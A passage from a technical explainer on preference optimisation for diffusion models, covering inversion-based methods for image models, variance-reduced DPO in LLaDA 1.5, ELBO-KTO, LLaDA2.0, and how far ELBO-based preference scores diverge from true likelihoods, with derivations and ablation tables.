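At least for small scores, dropping the factor thus changed the weighting from one with no likelihood interpretation to one that has such an interpretation for noised data. Liu and colleagues justified the change differently, citing experience from ordinary diffusion training that discarding the theoretical weights improves samples. Their experiment supports the constant over the derived schedule, but it didn't compare either with the likelihood weighting, so it doesn't show that closeness to an ELBO caused the improvement. Practitioners have not settled on the constant; *ColorFLUX* kept $\beta(1-t)^2$ for its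 flow model in 2026.

### Inversion in place of random noise

Several groups have tried to fix the uncontrolled step by replacing the forward process with something closer to the model's own paths. They object that freshly drawn Gaussian noise is unrelated to how the model would have produced the image. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, consider the resulting inaccuracy the main cause of slow training.

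The alternative relies on DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness after the initial noise. Because each of its steps is deterministic, one can run the sampler approximately backwards, from a finished image to the noisy states that would have led to it. This is DDIM inversion. InPO, by the same group, uses ten inversion steps to find a noisy state $x_t$ from which the model would return to roughly the given image in a single jump. It then computes the noise that this state implies,

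$$\tau_t = \frac{x_t - \alpha_t x_0}{\sigma_t},$$

and puts $\tau_t$ where Diffusion-DPO has the random $\epsilon$. The rest of the loss keeps its shape, with four squared errors inside a sigmoid.

The derivation is still approximate with inversion, which returns one noisy state where the posterior of a random denoising process has many. Lu and colleagues also approximate the reference model's distribution of noisy states by the policy's, and they run the inversion without the prompt because prompt guidance made the results worse. Even sampling from the policy's true posterior would not recover the original DPO score. The entropy cancels whenever both models' ELBOs use the same distribution over paths, so the result would be the path-level score $s_{\text{path}}$ from the start of the derivation, which is a difference of two ELBOs. The policy's ELBO would equal its log-likelihood, but the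 reference model's ELBO would still be below its log-likelihood.

The results mostly favour inversion. On SD1.5, InPO reached a median PickScore of 21.89, against 21.27 for Diffusion-DPO and 20.72 for the untuned model. Part of this gain came from supervised fine-tuning before the preference training. Without that stage, InPO's median was 21.76, which preserves about four fifths of its advantage over Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, where InPO skips the supervised stage, it won 59% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO according to PickScore and 66% according to HPS, another model of human preferences, but only 47% according to CLIP. A study with 16 participants also favoured InPO.

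A more accurate inversion helped surprisingly little. Going from three steps to thirty raised the median PickScore on SD1.5 from 21.83 to 21.96 and nearly quadrupled the computing time. If errors in the paths were the main weakness of Diffusion-DPO, a finer inversion should have helped more, unless three steps already remove most of the error.

SmPO-Diffusion, the method of the smoothed-preference paper, refines the idea in two ways. After fewer than ten inversion steps it evaluates the network once more at the estimated noisy state and corrects the estimate, a technique known as ReNoise. It also replaces the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from PickScore. A pair that PickScore considers a tie gets a multiplier of zero and leaves the model unchanged. Lu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on SD1.5, again reporting medians:

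| Method | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.195 |
| with inversion | 21.72 | 28.71 | 0.761 |
| with inversion and ReNoise | 21.87 | 29.01 | 0.778 |
| with smoothed labels as well | 22.08 | 29.31 | 0.885 |

Inversion accounts for most of the gain on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward and for about half of it on PickScore. The final row's PickScore result calls for some caution because PickScore also supplied the training labels. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preference score or noise paths, reached 21.64 on PickScore and 28.60 on HPSv2.1, almost the same as the row with inversion alone. On SD1.5 it is therefore hard to tell whether the gain comes from a better estimate of the objective or from a stronger pull towards the good images in the dataset. The SDXL comparison for InPO is easier to interpret because supervised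 fine-tuning damages that model, but the advantage there is smaller.

Both methods also appear to need much less GPU time. InPO took 57.6 GPU hours on SD1.5 and SmPO-Diffusion took 41.3, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO. These speed-ups of roughly four and five times are best taken as approximate, because both papers list 204.8 hours for the baseline even though one reports using Nvidia H800 GPUs and the other A800s.

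## Writing and estimating the objective for masked diffusion language models

The derivation is short for masked diffusion language models. LLaDA 1.5 replaces each log-likelihood in the DPO loss with an ELBO and keeps the likelihood weighting, so its expected preference score is a difference of ELBOs. This would not hold with the constant weights common in image training. The hard part is estimating the ELBOs from a handful of random masks. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper was published in final form at ACL in July 2026, attribute the instability of preference training mainly to noise in these estimates. Their remedy is variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO).

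### Two nested random draws

The bound with weight $1/t$, given earlier, masks each token independently with probability $t$. Zhu and colleagues use an equivalent version that fixes the number of masked tokens. For a response of $L$ tokens, one draws a number $l$ uniformly from 1 to $L$, masks $l$ tokens chosen at random, and averages

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{l}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid l,x)}\Big[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid z)\Big].$$

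The factor $L/l$ scales a sum over $l$ tokens up to the full length $L$. Both versions have the same expectation because, after averaging over the masking level, each gives a particular set of $l$ masked tokens the total weight $1/\big(l\binom{L}{l}\big)$.

The version with $1/t$ is much noisier than the version with $L/l$. Suppose the model gives every masked token a log-probability of −1, regardless of which other tokens are masked. A 100-token response then has an ELBO of −100, and the $L/l$ version returns −100 on every draw. The $1/t$ version returns minus the number of masked tokens, divided by $t$. At $t=0.001$, about 90% of draws mask no tokens and return 0, and most of the rest mask one token and return −1,000. The variance at level $t$ is $100(1-t)/t$, and its average over $t$ between 0 and 1 is infinite.

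Fixing the number of masked tokens does not remove all randomness. Take the two-token text from before, with probability 0.9 if the model reveals the left token first and 0.1 if it reveals the right token first. Say that with both tokens masked the model gives the left one probability 0.9 and the right one 0.2. With one token visible, it gives the right token probability 1 and the left token 0.5. Three masks are possible:

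| Masked tokens | Chance of the draw | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1/2 | $\log 0.9 + \log 0.2 = -1.715$ |
| left only | 1/4 | $2\log 0.5 = -1.386$ |
| right only | 1/4 | $2\log 1 = 0$ |

The average is −1.204, the ELBO calculated earlier for this text. No single draw equals that number, and the standard deviation of one draw is 0.71. A response of several hundred tokens has far more masks, and its estimates vary more.

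In general one draws $n_t$ masking levels and then $n_m$ masks at each level. Writing $\ell(z,l)$ for the bracketed expression above, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal{B}}_\pi(x) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{k=1}^{n_m}\ell\big(z^{(j,k)},l_j\big),$$

which uses $n = n_t n_m$ masked copies of the response. Putting such estimates in the place of the four ELBOs in the preference score gives an estimated score $\hat{s}_\theta$, and the training loss for the pair is $\hat{\mathcal{L}} = -\log\sigma(\hat{s}_\theta)$.

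Each estimate is unbiased, and the score adds and subtracts them, so the expected value of $\hat{s}_\theta$ is the true ELBO-based score $s_\theta$.

### Why an unbiased score gives a biased loss

Because the function $-\log\sigma$ is curved, its average over noisy scores differs from its value at the average score. Suppose the true score is 0 and the estimate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimate is right on average, but the loss is 0.313 in one case and 1.313 in the other. The average loss is therefore 0.813, while the loss at the true score is $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the noise adds 0.120 on average.

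A Taylor expansion around the true score gives the general rule. The linear term averages to zero because the estimate is unbiased, and with $v$ for the variance of $\hat{s}_\theta$ the quadratic term leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\hat{s}_\theta)\big] \approx -\log\sigma(s_\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(s_\theta)\big(1-\sigma(s_\theta)\big)\,v.$$

When the true score is near 0, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is about 1/4, so the expected loss rises by about $v/8$. In the example this gives 0.125, close to the exact 0.120. At a score of 3 the loss curves less, and the rise is only about $0.023v$. Because the curvature never exceeds 1/4, $v/8$ is an upper bound on the rise for every score and variance. It is a poor approximation when the noise is large. When the true score is 0, estimates of ±6.6, with a variance of 44, raise the expected loss by 2.6, while $v/8$ is 5.5.

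Averaging the loss over a larger batch of pairs reduces its variance but does not remove this upward shift, because the noise enters each pair's score before the sigmoid. The shift also depends on the policy, because $v$ does. Training can therefore lower the expected loss by making the score less variable, without improving the ranking of any pair.

Theorem 1 in the paper puts limits on both kinds of error. For a given preference pair, with expectations and variances taken over the random masks,

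$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\hat{\mathcal{L}} - \mathcal{L}\big|\Big] \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\hat{s}_\theta]}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}\big] \le 4\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat{s}_\theta],$$

where $\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(s_\theta)$ is the loss with exact ELBOs. The proof needs little more than the slope of $-\log\sigma$, which lies between −1 and 0, so that an error in the score causes an error in the loss of at most the same size.

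Both bounds are loose. The left-hand side of the first inequality is the average absolute error, though Zhu and colleagues call it the bias, and it includes random scatter that would cancel over many draws. The bias in the strict sense is at most $v/8$, which is below the theorem's limit whenever the variance is below 64. At a variance of 1, the theorem limits the average absolute error to 1, while the curvature limits the bias to 0.125. The factor of 4 in the second inequality is unnecessary. A variance is the smallest average squared distance from any fixed number, so choosing $\mathcal{L}$ as that number gives $\mathrm{Var}[\hat{\mathcal{L}}] \le \mathrm{Var}[\hat{s}_\theta]$.

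The theorem compares the noisy loss with the loss built from exact ELBOs, so it does not cover the disputed gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. The ACL version describes that gap slightly more cautiously than the 2025 preprint, saying in one place that it "can be small" but keeping the word "negligible" in another.

### Three ways to reduce the noise

Errors in the loss shrink with the variance of the score, and that variance has a simple form:

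$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{s}_\theta] = \beta^2\sum_{x \in \{x_w,x_l\}}\Big(\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_\theta}(x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x)\big] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_\theta}(x),\hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x)\big]\Big).$$

VRPO makes each ELBO estimate more accurate and also makes the policy's and the reference model's estimates err in the same direction. None of its three changes biases the score.

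Averaging more independent samples reduces the variance of the estimate in inverse proportion to their number. LLaDA 1.5 uses eight masked copies of each response, which multiplies the compute needed for preference training by about eight. The run took roughly 405 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, which Zhu and colleagues put at less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training.

*One mask per masking level.* For a fixed number of copies it is better to spread them over many levels than to repeat masks at one level. The variance of an ELBO estimate splits into a part due to the level and a part due to the choice of mask at that level:

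$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat{\mathcal{B}}_\pi(x)\big] = \frac{V_{\text{level}}}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n_t n_m}.$$

With $n = n_t n_m$ fixed, the mask part of the variance is always $V_{\text{mask}}/n$, and the level part is smallest when every copy has its own level. For the two-token text, $V_{\text{level}}$ is 0.261 and $V_{\text{mask}}$ is 0.240. Four copies give a variance of 0.125 with four levels, 0.190 with two levels and two masks at each, and 0.321 with four masks at a single level. All three choices use four network evaluations.

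When the policy and the reference model score identical masked copies of a response, much of the noise cancels in the difference between their estimates. For example, a mask that hides a rare name lowers both estimates. If each estimate has a variance of 100, the difference has a variance of 200 when the masks are drawn separately, but only 2 when they are shared and the estimates have a correlation of 0.99. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so with shared masks the estimated score is correctly zero at the first update. With separate masks, the estimated score would still be noisy.

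Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, but that name usually refers to pairing each draw with an opposite one so that their errors cancel in a *sum*. Reusing draws to cancel errors in a *difference* is the method of common random numbers, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* uses that name. Diffusion-DPO used the method for images in 2023, giving both models the same noisy image.

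Shared draws help only while the two models' estimates stay positively correlated. To check this, Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same masked copies of 128 examples at several points in training. The correlation between the ELBO estimates was 0.999985 after 20 steps and 0.99915 in the finished model. The variance that remains after cancellation is proportional to one minus the correlation, which grew more than fiftyfold. These correlations may also overstate the benefit of sharing draws, because they are computed across different texts, and both models' ELBOs will fall with text length in much the same way whichever masks are drawn.

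### The ablation

Zhu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs under seven sampling settings. The table below gives results on four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), IFEval (following explicit instructions) and Arena-Hard (difficult user requests, scored by another language model). The ACL version adds the row for naive DPO, and the figures in the other rows match the preprint's.

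| Setting (levels × masks) | Score variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before DPO | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| Naive DPO: 1 × 1, separate draws | – | – | 80.7 | 48.2 | 62.0 | 11.9 |
| 1 × 1, shared draws | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4, shared draws | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2, shared draws | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
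| 4 × 1, shared draws | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1, shared draws (LLaDA 1.5) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1, separate draws | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

The evidence is strongest for using more samples. Going from one masked copy to eight reduces the score variance from 44.0 to 1.0 and raises GSM8K from 80.1 to 83.3. Scores also improve on the other three benchmarks in the table and on all five that it omits. Four copies are enough for most of the gain. Going from four to eight doubles the computation, adds 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on HumanEval, and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

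The variance falls more than the theory predicts. With shared draws and one mask per level, the score is a plain average of independent terms, so for a fixed policy, going from one copy to four should cut the variance to a quarter, from 44.0 to 11. The measured value is 2.2. From four copies to eight, the variance halves, as expected. Zhu and colleagues estimated each variance from eight repetitions on 128 pairs, where a few pairs with extreme scores can dominate the result, so the value of 44.0 is probably too rough to support a precise ratio.

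Spreading the copies over levels reduces the variance from 7.3 to 4.7 to 2.2, in the predicted order. Scores on GSM8K and HumanEval follow the same order. Scores on IFEval and Arena-Hard do not quite follow it, although using four levels gives better scores than using one on both.

Sharing draws between the policy and the reference model greatly reduces variance, but its effect on benchmark scores is mixed. Giving the two models separate masks, still with four copies each, multiplies the score variance by almost a thousand, from 2.2 to 2183.7, and raises the variance of the loss from 0.0031 to 62.0. The training loss with separate draws is plotted on an axis that reaches 70, while the loss with shared draws stays around or below 1. Yet with separate draws, GSM8K drops only from 82.8 to 82.0, and Arena-Hard rises from 13.9 to 15.6, the best result of any setting. HumanEval falls the most,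 from 51.2 to 47.0.

With one copy, the effect of sharing is just as hard to see. Naive DPO, which uses separate draws, scores 0.6 points higher than its shared-draw counterpart on GSM8K and 2.4 points lower on HumanEval. Across all nine benchmarks, each setting scores higher on four, and they tie on one.

The gradient explains much of this. As with images, the reference model affects an update only through the weight $\sigma(-\hat{s}_\theta)$ on the pair's gradient, and that weight stays between 0 and 1 however large the score becomes. A variance of 2183.7 means a standard deviation of about 47. If the errors are roughly Gaussian and the true score is small, about 95% of the weights then lie below 0.05 or above 0.95, more or less at random. Their average is still near one half, so the average update still raises the winner's ELBO and lowers the loser's, but it depends almost not at all on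 whether the policy already ranks the pair correctly. The gradient variance rises only about fourfold, from 2.5 to 10.6, while the score variance rises a thousandfold.

The rest of the gradient's noise comes from the policy's own masks. Using more copies and more levels reduces this noise, but sharing the masks with the reference model does not. This fits the results on GSM8K, which follow the gradient variance more closely than the score variance in all but one of six settings. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues measured the gradient in only one layer of the network.

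They also derive a bound on the gradient's error that contains the variances of both the score and its gradient. The ablation does not contradict this theory, because an upper bound may be much larger than the actual error. But the result does weaken the case for using score variance as the main measure of an estimator's quality, at least when the variance is large enough to saturate the weights. Losing the weights might still do harm in a longer training run. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without them, and LLaDA 1.5 adds a small supervised loss to DPO to guard against instability.

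Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that benchmark results depend on generalisation as well as optimisation, and that separate draws may expose the model to more diverse patterns in the data. It is unclear how this would happen, because the policy trains on four masked copies of each response whether or not the draws are separate. Separate draws add four other copies that only the frozen reference model processes.

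Chance is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Each row of the table comes from one training run. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the full method with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.6 points on GSM8K, 0.7 on HumanEval and 0.9 on IFEval. Two runs of the same method could easily differ by the 0.8 points lost on GSM8K, but probably not by the 4.2 lost on HumanEval, unless noisier settings also vary much more between runs. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat runs for Arena-Hard, so it is unclear whether the 1.7-point gain is real.

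Across the repeated runs, the 95% confidence interval for LLaDA 1.5 lies above the original model's score on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. The interval includes the original score on MBPP, another programming test, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. VRPO also does better than naive DPO in a check on a public set of 10,000 mathematics pairs, though the differences are small. Naive DPO lowers the GSM8K score from 78.6 to 77.1, while VRPO raises it from 78.6 to 78.8.

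LLaDA 1.5's gains over its predecessor depend on how it generates answers. With plain diffusion sampling, it scores higher on all three benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues tested, by 2.5 points on GSM8K, 4.9 on HumanEval and 4.2 on IFEval. The gains are about as large or larger when it generates text block by block from left to right, which also gives the highest scores. When it keeps its most confident predictions and masks the others again, GSM8K rises by 0.9 points, but HumanEval falls from 49.4 to 47.0 and IFEval from 62.2 to 60.1. Improving the ELBO evidently does not improve results with every sampler.

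The masking levels that contribute the most noise differ between the score and the gradient. With the fraction of masked tokens fixed at 0.2, the score variance was 0.65 and the gradient variance was 16.4. At 0.8, the score variance rose to 1.26 and the gradient variance fell to 7.8. A schedule that favours levels with low score variance would therefore favour levels with high gradient variance. Zhu and colleagues leave adaptive schedules to later work. They also leave out tests of VRPO in online reinforcement learning, giving only a theoretical argument for it.

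### Averaging inside or outside the sigmoid

Diffusion-DPO and VRPO estimate the same kind of score but average different quantities. Diffusion-DPO computes each loss from a single noise level, and training averages these losses over levels. VRPO averages the ELBO estimates over several levels before computing the loss. The two procedures are identical when they use a single draw per pair.

Suppose that one pair has a score of 3 at one level and of −2 at another. Averaging inside the sigmoid gives a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. Averaging outside gives losses of 0.049 and 2.127, with a mean of 1.088. The updates differ as well:

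| | Weight at the level with score 3 | Weight at the level with score −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average inside the sigmoid (VRPO) | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average outside the sigmoid (Diffusion-DPO) | 0.05 | 0.88 |

With the average outside, the loss trains the model to rank responses correctly at each noise level separately and gives more weight to the levels where the ranking is wrong. With the average inside, a large margin at one level can make up for a negative margin at another. This is closer to the original DPO loss, which depends on a response only through its total log-likelihood.

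Averaging $n$ draws inside the sigmoid reduces the variance of the score, so the bias falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ and the loss approaches the one built from exact ELBOs. If the average is taken outside the sigmoid, more draws make the estimated loss more precise, but it still converges to the larger value in Jensen's inequality. Diffusion-DPO's batches of 2,048 pairs therefore reduce the noise in its gradient but don't bring its objective closer to the ELBO-based loss.

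Averaging inside has a practical drawback, because the weight on a pair's gradient then depends on all its draws together. The training loop must evaluate every masked copy before it can compute the weight for any of them. With the average outside, it can finish one draw and discard the intermediate results before starting the next. Zhu and colleagues did not train a version with the average outside, so their ablation cannot show how much of VRPO's benefit depends on this choice.

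### Labels without pairs

Users of a chatbot often mark a single answer as good or bad and never see an alternative. For such data, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* combines the ELBO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method modelled on the finding that people weigh losses and gains differently. The combination, ELBO-KTO, starts from the margin between policy and reference on one response, $\hat{r}_i = \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_\theta}(x_i) - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_i)$. For a batch of $m$ responses the loss is

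$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,y_i(\hat{r}_i - \hat{b})\big)\Big], \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{r}_j,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for a desirable response and −1 for an undesirable one, and $\lambda_i$ sets the weight of each class. The loss falls when the policy's margin on a desirable response rises above the baseline $\hat{b}$, or when its margin on an undesirable response sinks below it.

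The original KTO baseline is the KL divergence between policy and reference for the prompt, which would take a great deal of computation to estimate for a diffusion language model. ELBO-KTO instead uses the batch mean of the margins and does not differentiate through it. The mean requires no further estimation because the batch already contains all the margins, and subtracting it removes noise shared across the batch. No other baseline that is constant across a batch gives the centred margins a lower variance.

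The baseline raised the trained model's win rate against the original LLaDA under all three combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate that the paper tested. The model won between 55.5% and 60.6% of comparisons without a baseline, and between 64.7% and 65.9% with the batch mean as the baseline.

The theory parallels Theorem 1. Let $v$ be the variance of a margin estimate and $c$ the covariance between the estimates for two responses in the same batch. The variance of a centred margin is then $\Psi = \frac{m-1}{m}(v-c)$, and

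$$|\text{bias of the loss}| \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}\beta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\Psi}\big], \qquad \text{variance of the loss} \le \Big(\frac{\lambda_{\max}\beta}{4}\Big)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, class weights of 1 and a centred margin with a standard deviation of 10, the bias is at most 0.25 on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. The simple formula for $\Psi$ assumes the same variance for every response in the batch, which is doubtful because longer responses tend to have noisier ELBO estimates.

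The two losses also differ in curvature. DPO's $-\log\sigma$ is convex everywhere, so noise always raises the expected loss. KTO's $1-\sigma$ has no curvature at its centre, so the $v/8$ effect disappears for responses near the baseline. Farther from the baseline, noise raises the expected KTO loss for responses already on the correct side and lowers it for those on the wrong side.

As in VRPO, the gradient's error comes from noise in the weight of each response and noise in the gradient of its ELBO. ELBO-KTO therefore adopts VRPO's remedies, using one mask per level and sharing draws between the policy and the reference. Sharing draws across responses in a batch could raise $c$ and reduce $\Psi$ further, but the paper does not test this.

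The experiments use two public datasets. One, kto-mix-14k, has about 13,500 labelled training responses. The other, UltraFeedback-Binary, has 61,100 pairs, which the researchers split into single responses. They drew eight masked copies per response for the smaller dataset and four for the larger. GPT-4o-mini then compared answers to held-out prompts with those of the original LLaDA, in both orders and with ties split equally:

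| Answers compared with the original LLaDA's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Responses marked desirable in the dataset | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Responses marked undesirable in the dataset | 47.3% | 40.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini, a later model from the same company, gave ELBO-KTO 63.8% and 62.2%. On UltraFeedback-Binary, the trained model did about as well as the desirable responses it had learned from. The lead over LLaDA 1.5 does not show that unpaired labels are better than pairs, because ELBO-KTO was trained on data resembling the test prompts, while LLaDA 1.5 was trained on a much larger private collection. The paper does not include a fair comparison, which would require training a paired method on the same data.

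On standard benchmarks, training on UltraFeedback-Binary raised GSM8K from 79.5 to 82.8 and changed the other four results by at most a point. Removing desirable responses from kto-mix-14k lowered the win rate much more than removing undesirable ones, even with class weights that balanced the two groups. ELBO-KTO needs half as many network evaluations per example as DPO. The researchers computed the reference model's ELBOs once in advance to save memory, which still works with shared draws if the masks are stored too.

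### Block diffusion in LLaDA2.0

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, carried ELBO-based DPO over to diffusion language models of 16 and 100 billion parameters. These models write a text in blocks from left to right and use masked diffusion within each block. The bound follows this order. For a response divided into $K$ blocks,

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{block}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,z}\Big[w_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i\ \text{masked in block}\ k}\log p_\theta\big(x_k^i \mid x_{<k},\,z_k\big)\Big], \qquad w_t = \frac{-\alpha_t'}{1-\alpha_t},$$

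where $\alpha_t$ is the probability that a token is still visible at level $t$, $x_{<k}$ stands for the earlier blocks without any masks, and $z_k$ is the partly masked block $k$. If the masking probability grows linearly, $w_t$ is the familiar $1/t$. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, although the accompanying text has it.)

With a single block, the bound is the ordinary masked-diffusion ELBO, and with blocks of one token it equals the exact log-likelihood of an autoregressive model, because only one order remains. The finished LLaDA2.0 models generate in blocks of 32 tokens, so only the different orders within a block can make the bound loose. The bound also matches the order in which the sampler generates blocks, whereas LLaDA 1.5 trains with an ELBO for the whole response and then often generates block by block. Within a block, the LLaDA2.0 sampler still tends to fill in high-confidence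 tokens first, while the bound assumes random masks.

The DPO loss has the same four terms as before, with $\beta = 0.1$, and training uses 1.5 million preference pairs. Bie and colleagues estimate each ELBO from a single draw of the masking level and masks. The draw covers every block of the response, which averages out some of the noise from the masks but none from the masking level, which all blocks share. The formula does not specify whether the policy and the reference model receive the same masks. In the ablation for LLaDA 1.5, the single-copy setting with shared draws scored lowest or tied for lowest among six settings on seven of nine benchmarks.

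Bie and colleagues do more to reduce noise in the supervised training that precedes DPO. They avoid masking rates near 0 and 1, where gradients are noisy and there is little to learn. They also use antithetic sampling, pairing each mask with its complement so that every token is visible in exactly one of the two copies. Complementary masks would leave the ELBO estimate unbiased if masking rates were drawn uniformly, but cutting off the extreme rates would bias it by dropping part of the average that makes the sum a bound.

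The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 over a broad set of benchmarks, close to the 73.6 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an autoregressive model of the same year. This result shows that single-draw DPO can be part of a successful training recipe at this scale. But because the average reflects all stages of training, it doesn't show how much the preference stage contributed or how much a less noisy estimate would have helped.

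## How far the bound lies from the likelihood, and when the errors cancel

Even with unlimited samples, a DPO loss computed from ELBOs differs from one computed from log-likelihoods, because a gap remains between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. The difference between the losses depends more on how training changes this gap than on how large the gap is.

### The error in the preference score

Write $G_\pi(x) = \log \pi(x) - \mathcal{B}_\pi(x)$ for the gap of an output under a model. Replacing each log-likelihood in the original preference score by an ELBO plus a gap gives

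$$s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{ELBO}} + \beta\Big(\big[G_{\pi_\theta}(x_w) - G_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_w)\big] - \big[G_{\pi_\theta}(x_l) - G_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_l)\big]\Big).$$

The first bracket is the amount by which preference training has widened the gap on the winner, and the second is the corresponding amount for the loser. The error is zero if training changes both gaps equally or not at all. For example, if a model's ELBO were 50 below the log-likelihood for every text, both before and after training, the preference score would still be exact. The error is also zero at the first update, when the policy and the reference model are identical.

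Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both gaps are 20 under the reference model. Training widens the winner's gap to 22 and the loser's to 26. The error is then $0.1 \times (2 - 6) = -0.4$. If the ELBO-based score is 0.3, the true score is −0.1, so the pair looks correctly ranked under the loss even though the likelihoods have moved the wrong way.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the symmetric form of the DPO loss and the smoothness of the sigmoid reduce the error. Symmetry removes any change in the gap that the winner and loser share, and smoothness keeps the error in the loss no larger than the error in the score. But neither property makes the two changes in the gap equal, and there is reason to expect them to have opposite signs. The loss falls when the winner's ELBO rises, which a narrower gap can cause, and when the loser's ELBO falls, which a wider gap can cause. Both changes make the error negative,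 so they add up instead of cancelling, and the ELBO-based score is then too high.

Because two of the four ELBOs enter the score with a minus sign, the individual bounds offer no protection. A guaranteed minimum for the true score needs lower bounds on the terms with a plus sign and upper bounds, written $\mathcal{U}$, on those with a minus sign:

$$s_{\text{true}} \ge \beta\big[\mathcal{B}_{\pi_\theta}(x_w) - \mathcal{U}_{\pi_\theta}(x_l)\big] - \beta\big[\mathcal{U}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_w) - \mathcal{B}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_l)\big].$$

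The second bracket depends only on the frozen reference model, so it is constant for each pair. ELBO-based training therefore lacks an upper bound on the policy's likelihood of the loser.

### The problem of sign

Raising the ELBO raises a floor under the log-likelihood. Lowering it only lowers the floor, and the log-likelihood can stay where it was.

Take the two-token text from before, which has probability 0.9 if the model reveals the left token first and 0.1 if it reveals the right token first. Say that this text is the loser and that training cuts the second probability from 0.1 to 0.01. The two quantities become

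$$\mathrm{ELBO} = 0.5\log 0.9 + 0.5\log 0.01 = -2.355, \qquad \log p = \log(0.45 + 0.005) = -0.787.$$

The ELBO has fallen by 1.151, but the log-likelihood has fallen by only 0.094, about 8% as much. The rest of the ELBO's fall comes from the gap between the two, which has grown from 0.511 to 1.568. If training drove the second probability to zero, the ELBO would go to minus infinity, but the model would still produce the text 45% of the time.

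Cutting the *first* probability by the same factor, from 0.9 to 0.09, also lowers the ELBO by 1.151, but the log-likelihood falls by 1.661, nearly eighteen times as much as before. The ELBO can also move in the opposite direction from the log-likelihood. Changing the two starting probabilities to 0.98 and 0.04 lowers the ELBO by 0.416 but raises the text's probability from 0.50 to 0.51.

The gradients show where the difference comes from. For a latent-variable model,

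$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(x,z)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(x,z)\big].$$

The true gradient weights each route by how likely it is to have produced the output, so the two orders in the example get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the ELBO gives both orders a weight of 0.5, so when training suppresses the text, half of the weight falls on an order that accounts for a tenth of the text's probability.

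When the ELBO exaggerates a fall in the loser's likelihood, it also weakens later updates on the pair before the loser has become much less likely. With $\beta = 1$ and an unchanged winner, the cut from 0.1 to 0.01 gives an ELBO-based score of 1.151, which reduces the weight on the pair's gradient from 0.5 to 0.24. The true score is 0.094, which would reduce the weight only to 0.48.

The ELBO is a safer stand-in for winners, but raising it guarantees a higher log-likelihood only once it exceeds the old log-likelihood. If training changed the two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.45 each, the ELBO would rise from −1.204 to −0.799, but the text's probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.45.

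### An upper bound for the outputs to avoid

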